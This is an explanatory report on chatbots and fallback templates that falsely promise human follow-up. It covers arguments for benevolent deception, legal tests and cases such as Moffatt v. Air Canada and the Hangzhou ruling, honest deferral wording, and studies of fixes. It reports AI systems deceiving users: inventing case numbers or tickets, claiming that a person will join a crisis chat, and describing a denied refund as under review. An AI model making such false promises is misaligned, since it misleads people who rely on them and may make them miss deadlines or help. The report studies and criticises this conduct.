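An inexpensive experiment could settle much of this. Researchers could show several groups the same customer service chat with a different ending for each group: a callback promise with a deadline, "We're looking into it", "Your request is important to us", or a plain refusal. Participants would estimate the chance that someone from the company will get in touch, and say what they would do over the next two days. If the callback promise is an empty formula, the estimates for it should be about as low as those for the refusal. The answers would also show whether people take such a promise to mean a chance anywhere near 50%.

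People who imagine a missing refund may be less hopeful, or less suspicious, than people who are actually missing one. A better study would follow real customers and record whether those promised a follow-up wait until the deadline before contacting the company again. The operator would have to keep every promise made in the experiment to avoid misleading them.

### Can a soothing untruth serve the user?

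The other common defence is that users do believe the message and believing it does them good. An operator who has already argued that nobody believes the message cannot also use this defence, because the message can comfort only users who believe it.

In *Benevolent Deception in Human Computer Interaction*, Adar, Tan and Teevan (2013) use the term "benevolent deception" for deception aimed at benefiting the user as well as the developer. They argue that researchers have concentrated on malicious deception and neglected the useful kind. In Vice's *If My Smartphone Was Really That Smart It Would Lie to Me*, Adar cites a robot for rehabilitating arm movement as one of the ethically clearer cases, since the patient wants the treatment to work.

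Dummy thermostats in offices are an older example. The Prindle Institute (2016), an ethics centre, cites a survey in which 51 of 70 employers had installed them, reportedly cutting service calls by more than 75%. It also quotes the psychologist John Kounios, who considers the false sense of control "mildly therapeutic" and calls such deceptions white lies.

A fallback message that falsely promises follow-up can still comfort a customer. Suppose a customer discovers a strange charge at midnight, when nobody could deal with it before morning. "A specialist will review this tomorrow" lets him sleep, and if the charge then disappears by itself, the untruth has done him no harm. The seventeenth-century jurist Hugo Grotius would not have called this a lie. He argued that a person who cheers a sick friend with a falsehood has the friend's presumed consent, and that "no Wrong is done to him that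 is willing".

But a promise differs from a dummy thermostat because people make promises, as Ayres and Klass point out, so that others will plan around them. If the customer has until Friday to dispute the charge but, reassured by the message, waits for a specialist until Saturday, he loses the money. Dummy thermostats may also do harm by changing what people do, since some of the calls that employees stopped making could have been about heating that really was broken.

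Consent is also harder to presume than in Grotius's example. A friend at a bedside knows the patient and can judge what he would want to hear, but a chatbot's operator addresses strangers who came to get something done. Once a user asks whether the promise is true, as both Brooks and Zane Shamblin did, it is very hard to argue that he would rather not know. The Prindle Institute compares placebo buttons with medical placebos, which critics say violate a patient's autonomy and informed consent.

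The operator is also a poor judge of whether the user benefits, because it gains even if the user does not. Fewer service calls save a landlord money, and fewer transfers save a company staff time. Under Adar and colleagues' definition, the deception must aim to help the user as well as the operator. An operator would therefore need evidence that customers are better off for having believed the promise, and a high rating given as the chat closes would not be enough.

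Pacific Standard's *How Should We Program Computers to Deceive?* contrasts the case for benevolent deception with the principles of the industrial designer Dieter Rams, who held that a good product "does not attempt to manipulate the consumer with promises that cannot be kept". Rams's principle would be too strict if it ruled out every illusion in an interface. A "save" button does nothing in a program that already saves every keystroke, but a user who feels reassured after pressing it is right that the work is safe. The customer who goes to bed expecting a specialist to follow up is reassured by a false belief.

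An empty promise might do more good than harm only in the few cases where the problem will resolve itself, there is no deadline, and the user has nowhere better to turn. A friend might recognise such a case, but the writer of a fallback template cannot know which users can safely wait, because the template goes to everyone whose message the chatbot failed to understand.

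## What does the law say about a promise made by a chatbot?

Few laws mention chatbots' promises, so courts and regulators mostly apply older rules on misleading statements, fraud and careless advice. Most of these rules do not require proof that anyone meant to deceive. Suppose a company's chatbot tells a customer who disputes a charge, "Our team will review this within 24 hours", but no part of the system passes the dispute to staff. Whether the company has broken the law depends on where the customer lives, what the company knew and, in some places, what the customer lost by waiting.

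### Tests for a misleading promise

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on "unfair or deceptive" business conduct. In a letter to Congress, the FTC (1983) explained that it considers a statement, omission or practice deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably and is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what consumers choose or do about a product.

The FTC's examples of deceptive practices include "failure to perform promised services". The agency does not have to prove intent or show that the message fooled anyone, but evidence of intent can help its case. For instance, it presumes a claim is material if the seller knew or should have known that it was false.

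The promise of a review within 24 hours is an express claim, which the FTC presumes to be material, and a reasonable customer would expect a person to look at the dispute by the next day. The promise would therefore probably be deceptive the first time the chatbot sent it, whether a copywriter or a language model wrote it. "We're looking into it" would be a harder case, because the FTC sometimes needs outside evidence of what consumers understand by an implied claim, and it generally ignores exaggerations that ordinary consumers do not take seriously. The FTC also warns that routine disclaimers may not cure a deceptive message, so a notice under the chat window that AI can make mistakes might not protect the operator.

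Customers cannot sue under the FTC Act themselves. They have to use state law, including the law of fraud, where intention matters much more.

California's Civil Code defines one kind of deceit, known as promissory fraud, as "a promise, made without any intention of performing it". The customer must also show that the promiser meant them to rely on the promise, that they reasonably did so, and that they suffered a loss. The company could be exposed to such a claim if a manager approved the 24-hour promise knowing that no team existed, but probably not if an employee wrote it in good faith.

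In *Tarmann v. State Farm* (1991), a customer alleged that her insurer had promised to pay for car repairs and then had not. A California appeals court refused to recognise a claim for a false promise that was merely negligent. It also expected anyone suing a company for fraud to identify the person who spoke and their authority to speak, which is difficult when a language model wrote the sentence. A false claim that something has already been done may be easier to sue over. "Our team has received your dispute" is a statement of fact, and the Civil Code's definition of deceit includes false statements of fact that the speaker had no reasonable ground to believe.

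Under section 4 of the Australian Consumer Law, a statement about a future matter, which expressly includes doing something, is misleading if the person making it lacks reasonable grounds. A court will presume there were no reasonable grounds unless the company produces some evidence of them, so the customer does not have to find out how the chatbot works. That evidence could be a staffing rota or records from the review queue, but the company in this example would have neither. Good faith is not a defence to the general ban on misleading conduct in section 18, although a customer who wants damages must still prove a loss.

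The European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans misleading statements that are likely to make the average consumer take a decision they would not otherwise have taken. It applies both before and after a sale. It covers statements about complaint handling and the extent of the trader's commitments, and the decisions it protects include whether to exercise a contractual right. The directive could therefore apply when a customer puts off cancelling a subscription because a chatbot falsely said a review was under way.

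The trader's state of mind matters little under two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. In *CHS Tour Services* (2013), a travel agency advertised exclusive access to hotel rooms because the hotels had promised it in their contracts, but the hotels broke those contracts. The court held that the agency's care did not stop the advertisement from being misleading. By the same reasoning, a chatbot's promise of follow-up could be misleading even if the company didn't know that an outside contractor had stopped reading the queue. In *UPC Magyarország* (2015), a cable company gave one customer the wrong end date for a billing period. The court held that one unintentional mistake to one customer was enough. That reasoning fits a language model, which may make a particular false promise only once.

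The tests can also apply when the team exists but the deadline is unrealistic.

| Test | Must someone intend to mislead? | No team exists | The team usually takes three days |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC deception standard | No | Probably deceptive | Probably deceptive about the time |
| Promissory fraud in California | Yes | Fraud if somebody responsible knew and the customer lost by relying on it | Fraud only if somebody knew the deadline was false |
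| Australian Consumer Law | No | Misleading | Misleading, and the company's own records would help prove it |
| EU directive | No | Misleading if it is likely to change a customer's decision | Misleading if two extra days matter to that decision |

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known decision on a chatbot's statements is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, an online body that decides small claims.

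Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario in November 2022. The same day, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, which are discounts for people who travel because of a death in the family. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the discount by completing a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page on the same website that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt booked flights from Vancouver to Toronto and back, applied for the discount within a week, and spent months writing to the airline. In February 2023 an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot, but the airline still refused the refund.

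Moffatt, who had no lawyer, did not name a legal theory. The tribunal treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation, which requires five things: the company owed the customer a duty of care, it made an untrue or misleading statement, it did so negligently, the customer reasonably relied on the statement, and the customer suffered a loss as a result.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who decided the case, called this "a remarkable submission" because it implied that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He held that the chatbot was "just a part of Air Canada's website" and that the airline was responsible for all the information on it.

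The correct page did not help Air Canada either. Rivers saw no reason why customers should check one part of a company's website against another, and no way Moffatt could have known which part to trust. The airline also relied on contract terms in its tariff but did not give the tribunal a copy. Air Canada had to pay C$650.88 in damages, the difference between what Moffatt paid and the tribunal's calculation of the bereavement fare. Interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02.

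The decision does not bind courts, and Air Canada defended itself poorly. It did not say what kind of chatbot it used and said little about the care it had taken. A company with good testing records might defend itself better against a negligence claim, though it would have the same trouble blaming the chatbot.

Moffatt won because a false statement about an existing policy had cost them money. Rivers did not hold that the chatbot had made a contract, or that a company must do whatever its chatbot promises. A customer suing over the 24-hour review would first have to argue that the promise implied a team and a process already existed. They would then have to show a loss. Someone who waited a day and then phoned the company may have lost nothing a tribunal could measure, but someone who missed the deadline for disputing a charge could claim the amount of the charge.

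### The Hangzhou compensation promise

In China, the Hangzhou Internet Court rejected a claim over a much more explicit promise. Song and Wu's *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (2026) covers the judgment in People's Court Daily, the newspaper of the Supreme People's Court. The article's title calls the case the country's first tort suit over a generative AI "hallucination", meaning false information that a model makes up.

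In June 2025 a man surnamed Liang asked a general-purpose AI app about applying to a university, and the app gave him false information about a campus. When he corrected it, the app still replied that the campus existed and offered to pay him 100,000 yuan ($14,400, according to the Chinese news outlet Sixth Tone) if it was wrong. Liang then supplied admissions information from the university's own website. The app replied that it had made a mistake and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for 9,999 yuan.

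The court first considered whether the promise bound the company that ran the app. Under Chinese law, a binding promise requires an expression of intention by a person or organisation with legal capacity. The court gave four reasons why the company had not made one:

- An AI system has no legal personality, so it cannot act as the company's messenger, agent or representative.
- The company had not used the model as a tool for setting or communicating its own intentions.
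- Social attitudes and business customs did not yet give Liang a reasonable basis for trusting a randomly generated promise.
- Nothing showed that the company had ever agreed to be bound by what the model generated.

Liang also claimed that the false information had harmed him. The court treated the app as a service, not a product, so he had to prove fault. It described what a careful provider must do. Providers have a strict duty to screen out illegal content. They must warn users conspicuously that answers may be wrong, with an immediate warning in certain high-stakes situations. They must also use industry-standard technical measures to make answers more reliable.

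The company had put notices on the welcome page, in the user agreement and in the chat interface. It also used retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant documents for the model to draw on. The court decided that the company had taken reasonable care. Liang said he had missed a chance to apply and had spent time and money checking the information and pursuing his claim, but he gave no evidence of these losses. The court also found that the false information had not materially affected his decision about where to apply. It dismissed the suit, and neither side appealed.

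### Why the customer won in one case and lost in the other

Neither decision treated the chatbot as a legal person. This prevented Air Canada from passing responsibility to its chatbot in the British Columbia case, but it helped the company in the Hangzhou case, because the app could not make a promise on the company's behalf.

The two chatbots also served different purposes. Air Canada's answered questions about the airline's fares on its own website, where a customer would expect the company to know the answer. Liang was using a general-purpose app to ask about a university that had no connection to the app's developer. The offer of 100,000 yuan was not tied to any compensation scheme the company ran, and it appeared in the middle of an argument.

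Even under the same law, the two cases would probably have ended differently because of reliance and loss. Moffatt bought two flights because of the chatbot's answer. Liang had already told the Hangzhou app that it was wrong by the time it promised compensation, so he could hardly claim that the promise had led him to believe the app's claim about the campus.

The companies' evidence mattered too. The tribunal and the Hangzhou court both considered whether the operator had taken reasonable care, but Air Canada offered little evidence on this, while the Hangzhou company showed the court its warnings and technical measures. The decisions are in some tension over warnings, because the tribunal did not expect Moffatt to check the chatbot's answer against a linked page, whereas the Hangzhou court gave the company considerable credit for telling users that the app could be wrong. Relying on the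 Hangzhou decision may be risky in customer service, because a general warning about errors does little to inform a customer that "our team" does not exist.

The Hangzhou reasoning is also weaker for a stored template. If an employee wrote "Our team will review this within 24 hours" and loaded it into the chatbot, the company did use the software to communicate its own message. That promise would be harder to call random, and customers have better reason to trust it.

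Chinese companies are nevertheless making the Hangzhou company's argument about ordinary customer service. *《顾客联络服务 人工与智能客户服务协同要求》实施 AI与人工客服流转规则有“标”可依* (2026), a report in China's Legal Daily (法治日报), describes complaints that the China Consumers Association received in the first half of the year. Chatbots had made clear promises about fees, discounts and after-sales policies, and customers had bought things because of them. The companies then refused to honour the promises, arguing that an AI answer did not represent their position or that text from an algorithm had no legal effect. In another complaint, a platform's staff told a customer that its chatbot's promise of a coupon did not count. These cases look much more like Moffatt's than Liang's, because the chatbots were describing their own companies' terms.

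National guidance has not settled the question. In *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes*, Zhao explains the opinions that the Supreme People's Court issued on 7 September 2026 to guide lower courts. They make fault the default basis for liability when AI causes harm, as the Hangzhou court had done, and place responsibility on the people and companies that develop, provide or use a system. Judges should consider, among other things, how far those parties could foresee and control the risk. An operator can foresee with certainty a false promise in its own template. But the guidance concerns liability for harm, and a customer who wants a company to honour a chatbot's offer is making a different kind of claim.

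### When the law requires a human review

Some users are entitled to a human review whatever the chatbot promises. For them, an empty promise of follow-up may hide a breach of the separate duty to provide that review.

The EU's Digital Services Act has applied to online platforms in general since February 2024. If a platform removes a user's post or suspends an account, Article 20 requires it to offer a free internal complaints system for at least six months. Qualified staff must supervise the decisions, and the platform may not make them by automated means alone. Many users would take "Our team will review this" to promise more than that, because staff can supervise decisions without reading every appeal. The article also requires timely decisions but doesn't set a 24-hour limit. A platform could therefore follow Article 20 and still mislead a user about who will read the appeal or when.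 Very small platforms are generally exempt.

For more ordinary enquiries, Article 12 of the same act requires online intermediaries, including platforms, to give users a way to contact them that does not rely solely on automated tools. A chatbot that promises contact with a person cannot satisfy this rule if users cannot reach one.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a narrower right. Article 22 covers decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects, such as an automatic refusal of credit. If a company makes such a decision because it is necessary for a contract or because the customer has consented, the customer can ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result. The company normally has a month to tell the customer what it has done about the request. A chatbot that fails to understand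 a question about a meter has probably not made such a decision. But if a lender's chatbot tells a rejected applicant "Our team will review this", it may well be responding to a request that the lender must act on. The European Commission proposed changes to Article 22 in November 2025 but kept the right to human intervention.

Since June 2026, rules under Directive 2023/2673 have given customers across the EU another right when they buy financial services at a distance. If a company explains its services through an online tool such as a chatbot, the customer can get human help on request before signing a contract, and in justified cases afterwards.

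Spain has gone further with Law 10/2025 on customer service, which covers large companies and providers of basic services such as energy and water. It lets customers who reach an automated system ask for a person. Companies were given twelve months to adapt, and for most of them that period ends in late December 2026.

China's new voluntary standard on combining human and AI customer service took effect on 1 September 2026. According to 法治日报, companies that follow it should make the route to a person easy to find and transfer customers automatically after repeated failures, signs of distress or an emergency. They should also pass on the customer's details and history so that the customer does not have to explain the problem again. Companies face no penalty simply for ignoring the standard, but Wu Yansong, who helped draft it, expects regulators and courts to refer to it when they judge whether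 a service was poor. He also recommends that companies treat their AI's answers as company commitments, which would do much to solve the coupon problem.

The United States has no general federal right to reach a person in customer service. In its 2023 review of chatbots in banking, the CFPB warned that companies risk breaking the law if their chatbots don't comply with the same consumer finance laws that apply to the processes they replace. But the agency wrote in a footnote that it was not imposing obligations or interpreting any statute, so the review did not create a right to a human.

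The laws behind the CFPB's chatbot warning remain. The agency withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, but these were documents such as policy statements and advisory opinions, while the chatbot review was a research report with no rules to cancel. Under the federal rules on electronic payments, for example, a bank that receives notice of an error on an account generally has ten business days to investigate, or must provide provisional credit if it needs longer. A chatbot's promise of a review does not pause that duty. The prospect of a broader rule has weakened, however. In August 2024 the CFPB announced plans to require financial companies to connect customers to a person at the press of a single button, but it had not issued such a rule when the administration changed in January 2025.

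Since January 2026, California has required operators of "companion chatbots" to maintain a procedure for responding when users express suicidal thoughts, including referring them to a crisis service. A referral to a crisis line would comply with this part of the law, which does not require a person to take over the conversation. It is debatable which general-purpose chatbots the law covers.

### Complaints and investigations still open

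In *Christopher “Kirk” Shamblin and Alicia Shamblin v. OpenAI, Inc*, Zane Shamblin's parents are suing three OpenAI companies and the chief executive, Sam Altman, for damages and a court order requiring safeguards. They filed the suit in Los Angeles County, and it is now part of the coordinated proceeding in San Francisco. They have asked for a jury, but the case has not gone to trial.

The Shamblins mainly argue that ChatGPT was a defective product that OpenAI released without adequate testing or warnings. If the California court agrees that ChatGPT is a product, it could consider whether the design was defective without first finding that OpenAI had been careless. The Hangzhou court treated an AI app as a service partly because it thought product liability, which does not depend on fault, would burden the industry too heavily. ChatGPT's false promises that a human would step in could support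 the Shamblins' case as examples of how the design failed. The promises could also fit a claim about misleading statements, but that claim would raise the question of whether Shamblin had believed them.

The parents also reject any user agreement that OpenAI might rely on, arguing that they never signed one and that any agreement with their son is void. Air Canada lost its contract defence because it did not produce the contract, but OpenAI probably will produce its own.

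KIRO 7 reported that Daniel Fisk Bennett had filed a complaint with Washington's attorney general but gave no outcome. The office normally forwards a consumer's complaint to the business and asks for a response, and it does not act as the consumer's lawyer. It can also investigate under the state's Consumer Protection Act, which bans deceptive business conduct whether or not the business intended to deceive. An investigation could help here because the attorney general can demand company records, and Meta's records should show whether the case number was real. Fisk Bennett could also sue under the act himself, but he would have to prove an injury to his business or property. Delayed income from his videos might qualify if the chatbot's false claim caused the delay.

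The FTC is investigating AI companies too, but fallback messages are not among the known subjects of its inquiry. In October 2026, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the agency had confirmed an inquiry into possible consumer protection violations. The agency reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that the agency also wanted testimony from Anthropic's executives.

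The FTC (2026) separately asked for comments until 31 July on a proposed policy statement about companies that distort their AI systems' answers for undisclosed ideological reasons. The proposal does not deal with promises of follow-up. But Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that the agency restated its deception test and said that AI products are not exempt from it. On that reading, the FTC would not need a new rule to act against a company whose chatbot promises a review that nobody will carry out.

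## What does an honest deferral say?

An honest deferral says what the chatbot cannot do, promises only what has been arranged, and tells the user how else to get help. Tang and colleagues give a short example: "I can't act after this chat ends; set a phone alarm." That is enough for a user who wants a reminder, but a customer with a wrong bill needs to know more, especially if staff are supposed to deal with it.

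### The parts of the message

Suppose a customer asks a water company's chatbot why a bill has doubled, and the chatbot opens a ticket for the billing team. A complete reply might read:

> I can't see why your bill doubled, so I've sent the question to our billing team as case 4417. You should get a confirmation email in the next few minutes. The team will email you an answer by 5 p.m. on Thursday. If you haven't heard by then, or would rather not wait, you can call the number on your bill and quote the case number. The bill is still due on the 30th.

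The opening names one specific thing the chatbot cannot do. "I can't help with that" would be less accurate, because a customer could take it to mean the company can't help either.

The confirmation email lets the customer check that the case exists. A case number alone is weak evidence because a language model can make one up, and Meta's chatbot told Daniel Fisk Bennett that it had. An email from the ticket software, or a page in the customer's account, is better evidence because the model does not write it. One instruction that Tang and colleagues tested forbids the model to say a ticket is filed unless a tool call has returned a confirmation. Operators can apply the same rule to a stored template by sending it only after the ticket system returns a number.

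The reply also says who will act and by when. Staff need to see that deadline too, or they won't know the chatbot has promised anything. In Tang and colleagues' simulated deployment, the ticket tool has fields for the requested action and a due date, and the escalation tool has a field for how to contact the user. The date should be based on the team's past response times, not its target. If the team answers half its tickets within a day and nearly all within three, the chatbot should say three days.

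The chatbot usually cannot detect an abandoned handoff, so telling the customer what to do if Thursday passes without an answer limits the harm. The last sentence of the reply also limits harm, because a customer who believes a case is open may assume the payment date is on hold.

If the chatbot cannot arrange a follow-up, it should say something like "I haven't sent this to anyone." Otherwise the user may assume somebody has seen the conversation. Steven Adler, who studied Allan Brooks's transcript, told Nolan that people know AI makes mistakes but still hope there are "humans watching the system and catching the worst edge cases". The chatbot should not claim "Nobody will ever read this chat", because many companies review samples of conversations.

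### Five templates rewritten

The versions below are for the same invented water company. Each middle version is honest only if the arrangement it describes exists.

| Template | If the deployment can keep the promise | If it cannot |
|---|---|---|
| "I'll look into it." | "I can't tell yet whether your payment has cleared. I've scheduled a check for 9 a.m. tomorrow, and the result will appear in this chat. You can see the check under 'Scheduled'. If there's no result by 10, or you need an answer today, call the number on your bill." | "I can't tell whether your payment has cleared, and I can't check after this chat ends. Your bank can tell you today, or you can call the number on your bill." |
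| "I've escalated this." | "I can't correct a meter reading, so I've sent yours to the metering team as case 4420. It's in your account under 'My cases'. They'll reply there by Friday. If they don't, or if you have no water, call the number on your bill." | "I can't correct a meter reading or send this chat to the people who can. Please call the number on your bill and have a photo of the meter ready." |
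| "Someone will be in touch." | "I can't change your payment plan. An adviser will call you on the number ending 482 between 9 and noon on Thursday. You'll get a text confirming this, with a link to change the time. If nobody has called by noon, or you'd rather not wait, call the number in the text." | "I can't change your payment plan or arrange a call. Nobody will call you because of this chat. Advisers are on the number on your bill, weekdays from 9 to 5." |
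| "Your feedback has been passed on." | "I've added your comment to the list our app team reads every Monday, and you can see it under 'My feedback'. They don't reply to comments. If you'd like an answer, please use the complaints form." | "I can't pass comments to staff. If you'd like someone to read yours, please paste it into the feedback form on our Contact page." |
| "This will be reviewed." | "I can't decide on a refund. A member of the refunds team will read your claim and email you a decision by 12 June. You can follow claim 871 in your account and add documents there. If you've heard nothing by then, use the complaints form." | "I can't decide on a refund, and this chat hasn't started a claim. To start one, fill in the refund form by 30 June." |

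An operator can store the right-hand versions as fixed text. The middle versions need a real date, case number or phone number, which the software has to fill in each time. If the ticket system returns an error instead of a case number, the software should send the right-hand version.

The feedback row contains a smaller promise than the others because a comment often needs no answer, but leaving the customer expecting one would still be misleading.

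Adding "may" doesn't fix any of these templates. "Someone may be in touch" is hard to prove false, but a customer could still wait for a call that nobody has arranged.

### What developers ask of their models

An operator can rewrite a template, but a language model's replies depend partly on how its developer trained it. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, tells the model that if it cannot fulfil an instruction, it "should be explicit about this" and then do what it can. It also tells the model not to claim that it used a tool or double-checked its work unless it did, so a model that followed this rule would not invent a ticket.

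Neither rule clearly covers "Our team will call you." The sentence is not a claim about anything the model has done, and the model may have no information showing that the team will never hear about it.

OpenAI updated its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 and reorganised it around five values, including honesty and transparency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes this as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. A model that cannot tell whether anyone reads its tickets should therefore not write as if it can. Another value is helping people understand, choose and act for themselves, which is a good reason to tell users where else to go.

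The Model Spec update probably changes little for fallback messages. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found them similar in philosophy and in practice. The Spec describes OpenAI's aims, and OpenAI writes that its production models "do not yet fully reflect" it, as KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) points out.

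Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, describes the character and conduct the company wants from Claude. It rules out even white lies and says Claude should be "diplomatically honest, but not dishonestly diplomatic". Its standards of good professional work include being honest about what you did and didn't do, and doing what you say you'll do. Whatever the operator's instructions, Claude should by default tell users what it can't help with so that they can look for help elsewhere.

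That default covers the first part of an honest deferral and gives the reason for the last part. But the constitution has no specific rule about promising that an operator's staff will act. A model that intends to be honest could still promise a callback because it wrongly believes someone will see the request.

Some system prompts, the instructions a model receives before a conversation starts, are more specific. Anthropic publishes the prompts for its Claude apps. In the May 2025 prompt for Claude Opus 4, the company instructed the model to tell dissatisfied users that it cannot retain or learn from the conversation, and that they can send feedback to Anthropic with the thumbs-down button. This is a good replacement for "Your feedback has been passed on", because it names a real channel and lets users decide whether to use it. This answer does not tell users whether anyone will reply, and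 it would be a poor response to a report as serious as Brooks's.

Users have extracted what appears to be ChatGPT's 2025 system prompt for GPT-5. These unofficial copies state that the model cannot work in the background and must neither ask users to wait nor estimate when a result will be ready. That would rule out "I'll look into it and get back to you", but not a promise that a support team will do the same.

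Wilkins reports that one of Adler's main recommendations is that companies stop misleading users about what their AI can do. Adler also told Nolan that companies should do more to spell out the behaviour they don't want and then measure whether it happens. Published rules do only the first. Adler also wants support teams to include people trained to handle reports like Brooks's.

### A user in crisis

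A user who is given the number of a crisis line can try it at once, because the service exists whatever the chatbot does next, while a user who is promised a person can only wait for one to join the conversation. According to his parents' complaint, ChatGPT mostly promised Zane Shamblin that a person would join.

A chatbot that cannot reach anyone might write to a user in the United States: "Please call or text 988 now. It has trained counsellors day and night. If you are in immediate danger, call 911. I'm an AI, and I can't bring a person into this chat or alert anyone for you." The phone numbers come first because someone in distress may not read the whole message. The last sentence is still needed so that the user doesn't wait for help to arrive in the chat.

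The operator has to keep such details current and suited to the user's country. In its published prompts, Anthropic has told Claude not to send people to the US National Eating Disorders Association's helpline, which has closed, and to name another organisation's line instead. A chatbot can also make false promises about services its operator does not run. Because crisis lines' practices vary, Anthropic has told Claude in those prompts not to give firm assurances that a line is confidential or will not involve the authorities.

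If the operator has counsellors who can join a chat, the chatbot should give the crisis number while it tries to connect the user. It should not say that someone has joined until they have.

Developers differ in what they require of operators in these cases. In the 2025 Spec, OpenAI promises easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information in its own consumer products, such as ChatGPT. It encourages but does not require companies that build on its models to do the same. Anthropic's constitution requires Claude to refer people to emergency services or give basic safety information when a life is at risk, even if the operator has restricted Claude to another subject.

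### A refusal whose reason must stay secret

Sometimes a chatbot cannot say why it is refusing. For example, a bank that suspects money laundering may freeze an account, and in some countries warning the customer about an investigation would be a crime. "We're having a technical problem" would be a lie. "Our team is reviewing this and will contact you" might be false, and if true, it might reveal too much.

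The chatbot can withhold the reason for the hold without inventing a false one: "I can't discuss the hold on this account or say when it will end. I haven't arranged for anyone to contact you. You can ask at a branch or make a formal complaint, but branch staff may not be able to explain the hold either." The customer learns nothing about the investigation but knows not to wait for a call or count on getting an explanation at a branch.

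Both OpenAI and Anthropic allow a chatbot to withhold its reason for refusing. OpenAI's rule on being explicit about limits has an exception for privileged information, and under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should say what it can't help with "even if not why". Knowing that the chatbot has refused matters more to the user than knowing why.

### An operator who wants customers kept confident

An operator might instruct its chatbot, "Always keep customers confident that we are handling their problem." The chatbot can follow this instruction honestly only if staff are working on the problem. Otherwise it has to either disobey the instruction or mislead the customer, as in the Era by Eon task, where the operator wanted a denied refund described as under review.

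OpenAI's models follow a chain of command in which the operator's instructions normally override the user's. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that OpenAI wants models to follow this order even when some people would disagree with the result in a particular case. Otherwise, OpenAI argues, it would be deciding moral questions for everyone. In the 2025 Spec, the rule against lying was a default that operators could override, so it did little to stop an operator determined to reassure customers falsely.

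The 2025 Spec justifies giving operators so much freedom partly on the assumption that those who restrict users too much will lose out to competitors. Competition may correct restrictions that customers notice, but it is much less likely to correct false reassurances, because customers who never get a call may blame a busy support team and cannot compare how many of each company's tickets are real.

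Anthropic's constitution lets operators limit what Claude discusses and choose its tone, but they cannot turn it against its users' interests, and the constitution's honesty rules still apply.

Under either document, a model can usually read the instruction charitably. Mowshowitz notes that the new Spec discusses at length how to follow both the letter and the spirit of an instruction. An operator that asks the chatbot to keep customers confident probably wants them to stay, and may not have considered cases where nobody is handling the problem. The chatbot could write, "You can sort this out today by calling the billing team, who can correct the bill while you're on the line." If that is true, it is more reassuring than a vague promise. A stored template can't interpret instructions, so the operator has to make this choice when writing it.

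### Do plain limits drive users away?

Companies have some reason to fear losing customers if they are frank. *Machines vs. Humans* (Luo, Tong and colleagues, 2019) reports a field experiment that randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to receive sales calls from chatbots or human workers. Chatbots that did not disclose that they were machines sold as much as proficient workers. When a chatbot disclosed this at the start, purchase rates fell by more than 79.7%, and customers became curt and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic.

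That is a very large effect, but these chatbots had called people to sell them something, and they disclosed that they were chatbots rather than what they could or couldn't do. When a customer has already asked for help and not received it, admitting a limit can do little further harm.

Experiments on refusals suggest that people mainly dislike being turned away without an explanation or an alternative. *"As an AI Language Model, I Cannot"* (Wester, Schrills and colleagues, 2024) compared four styles of refusal in two studies, one about technical limits and the other about policy restrictions. Participants found brief refusals that gave no reason more frustrating, less useful and less appropriate than the other styles. They generally liked refusals that redirected them to something the model could do. Companies are therefore right to worry about cold messages, but an honest deferral gives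 the explanation or alternative that those messages lack.

Ashktorab, Jain and colleagues (2019) found much the same in *Resilient Chatbots*. They showed 203 people scenarios in which a chatbot failed to understand a request and asked them to compare eight ways of recovering. People generally preferred a chatbot that offered options or explained what had gone wrong, because they could act on the reply. The conversations were imagined, so participants had no bill or refund at stake.

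Admitting a limit can lower users' trust in a chatbot and still help them. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the AI's answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", participants trusted it less and agreed with it less often, but they got more questions right. A company that measures only trust would count this as a failure. For callbacks, the equivalent benefit would be that customers phone the billing team today instead of waiting for a call that the chatbot can't arrange.

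The closest evidence on waiting for a person comes from telephone queues. In *Numbers or Apologies?*, Munichor and Rafaeli (2007) varied what callers heard on hold in 123 real calls. Callers who heard their place in the queue hung up less often and rated the call more highly than those who heard music or apologies. In a second study, with 83 people in a simulated queue, a sense of progress explained the difference. This favours a deferral with a case page and a date over "We're sorry, someone will be with you soon", provided the queue is really moving.

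A much larger experiment tested whether a company loses customers over time by being frank. In *Improving Customer Compatibility with Operational Transparency*, Buell and Choi (2019) worked with a bank and 393,036 people who were considering a credit card. Some of them saw each card's drawbacks as well as its benefits. This made no significant difference to how many opened an account. Among those who did, the people who had seen the drawbacks spent 9.9% more each month and were 20.5% less likely to cancel. Part of the gain probably came from people choosing a card that suited them better, and a customer with a broken meter has no such choice.

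None of these experiments compared an honest deferral with an empty promise and then followed customers past the date the promised call was due.

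## Which fixes work, and what do they cost?

Operators can edit a stored template, but for generated replies they have to change the model's instructions or check each reply before users see it. These fixes prevent many empty promises, but they don't help a customer whose ticket no one reads, because that depends on how the operator runs its queues.

### Three fixes for generated promises

Tang and colleagues tried three fixes on the four open-weight models in their benchmark and compared each with the same models' ordinary replies.

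The easiest fix is to add a short statement of facts to the system prompt. For a chatbot without tools, the facts are that the model runs only when the user writes, does not remember past conversations and cannot contact anyone. The statement includes no advice about what the model should write.

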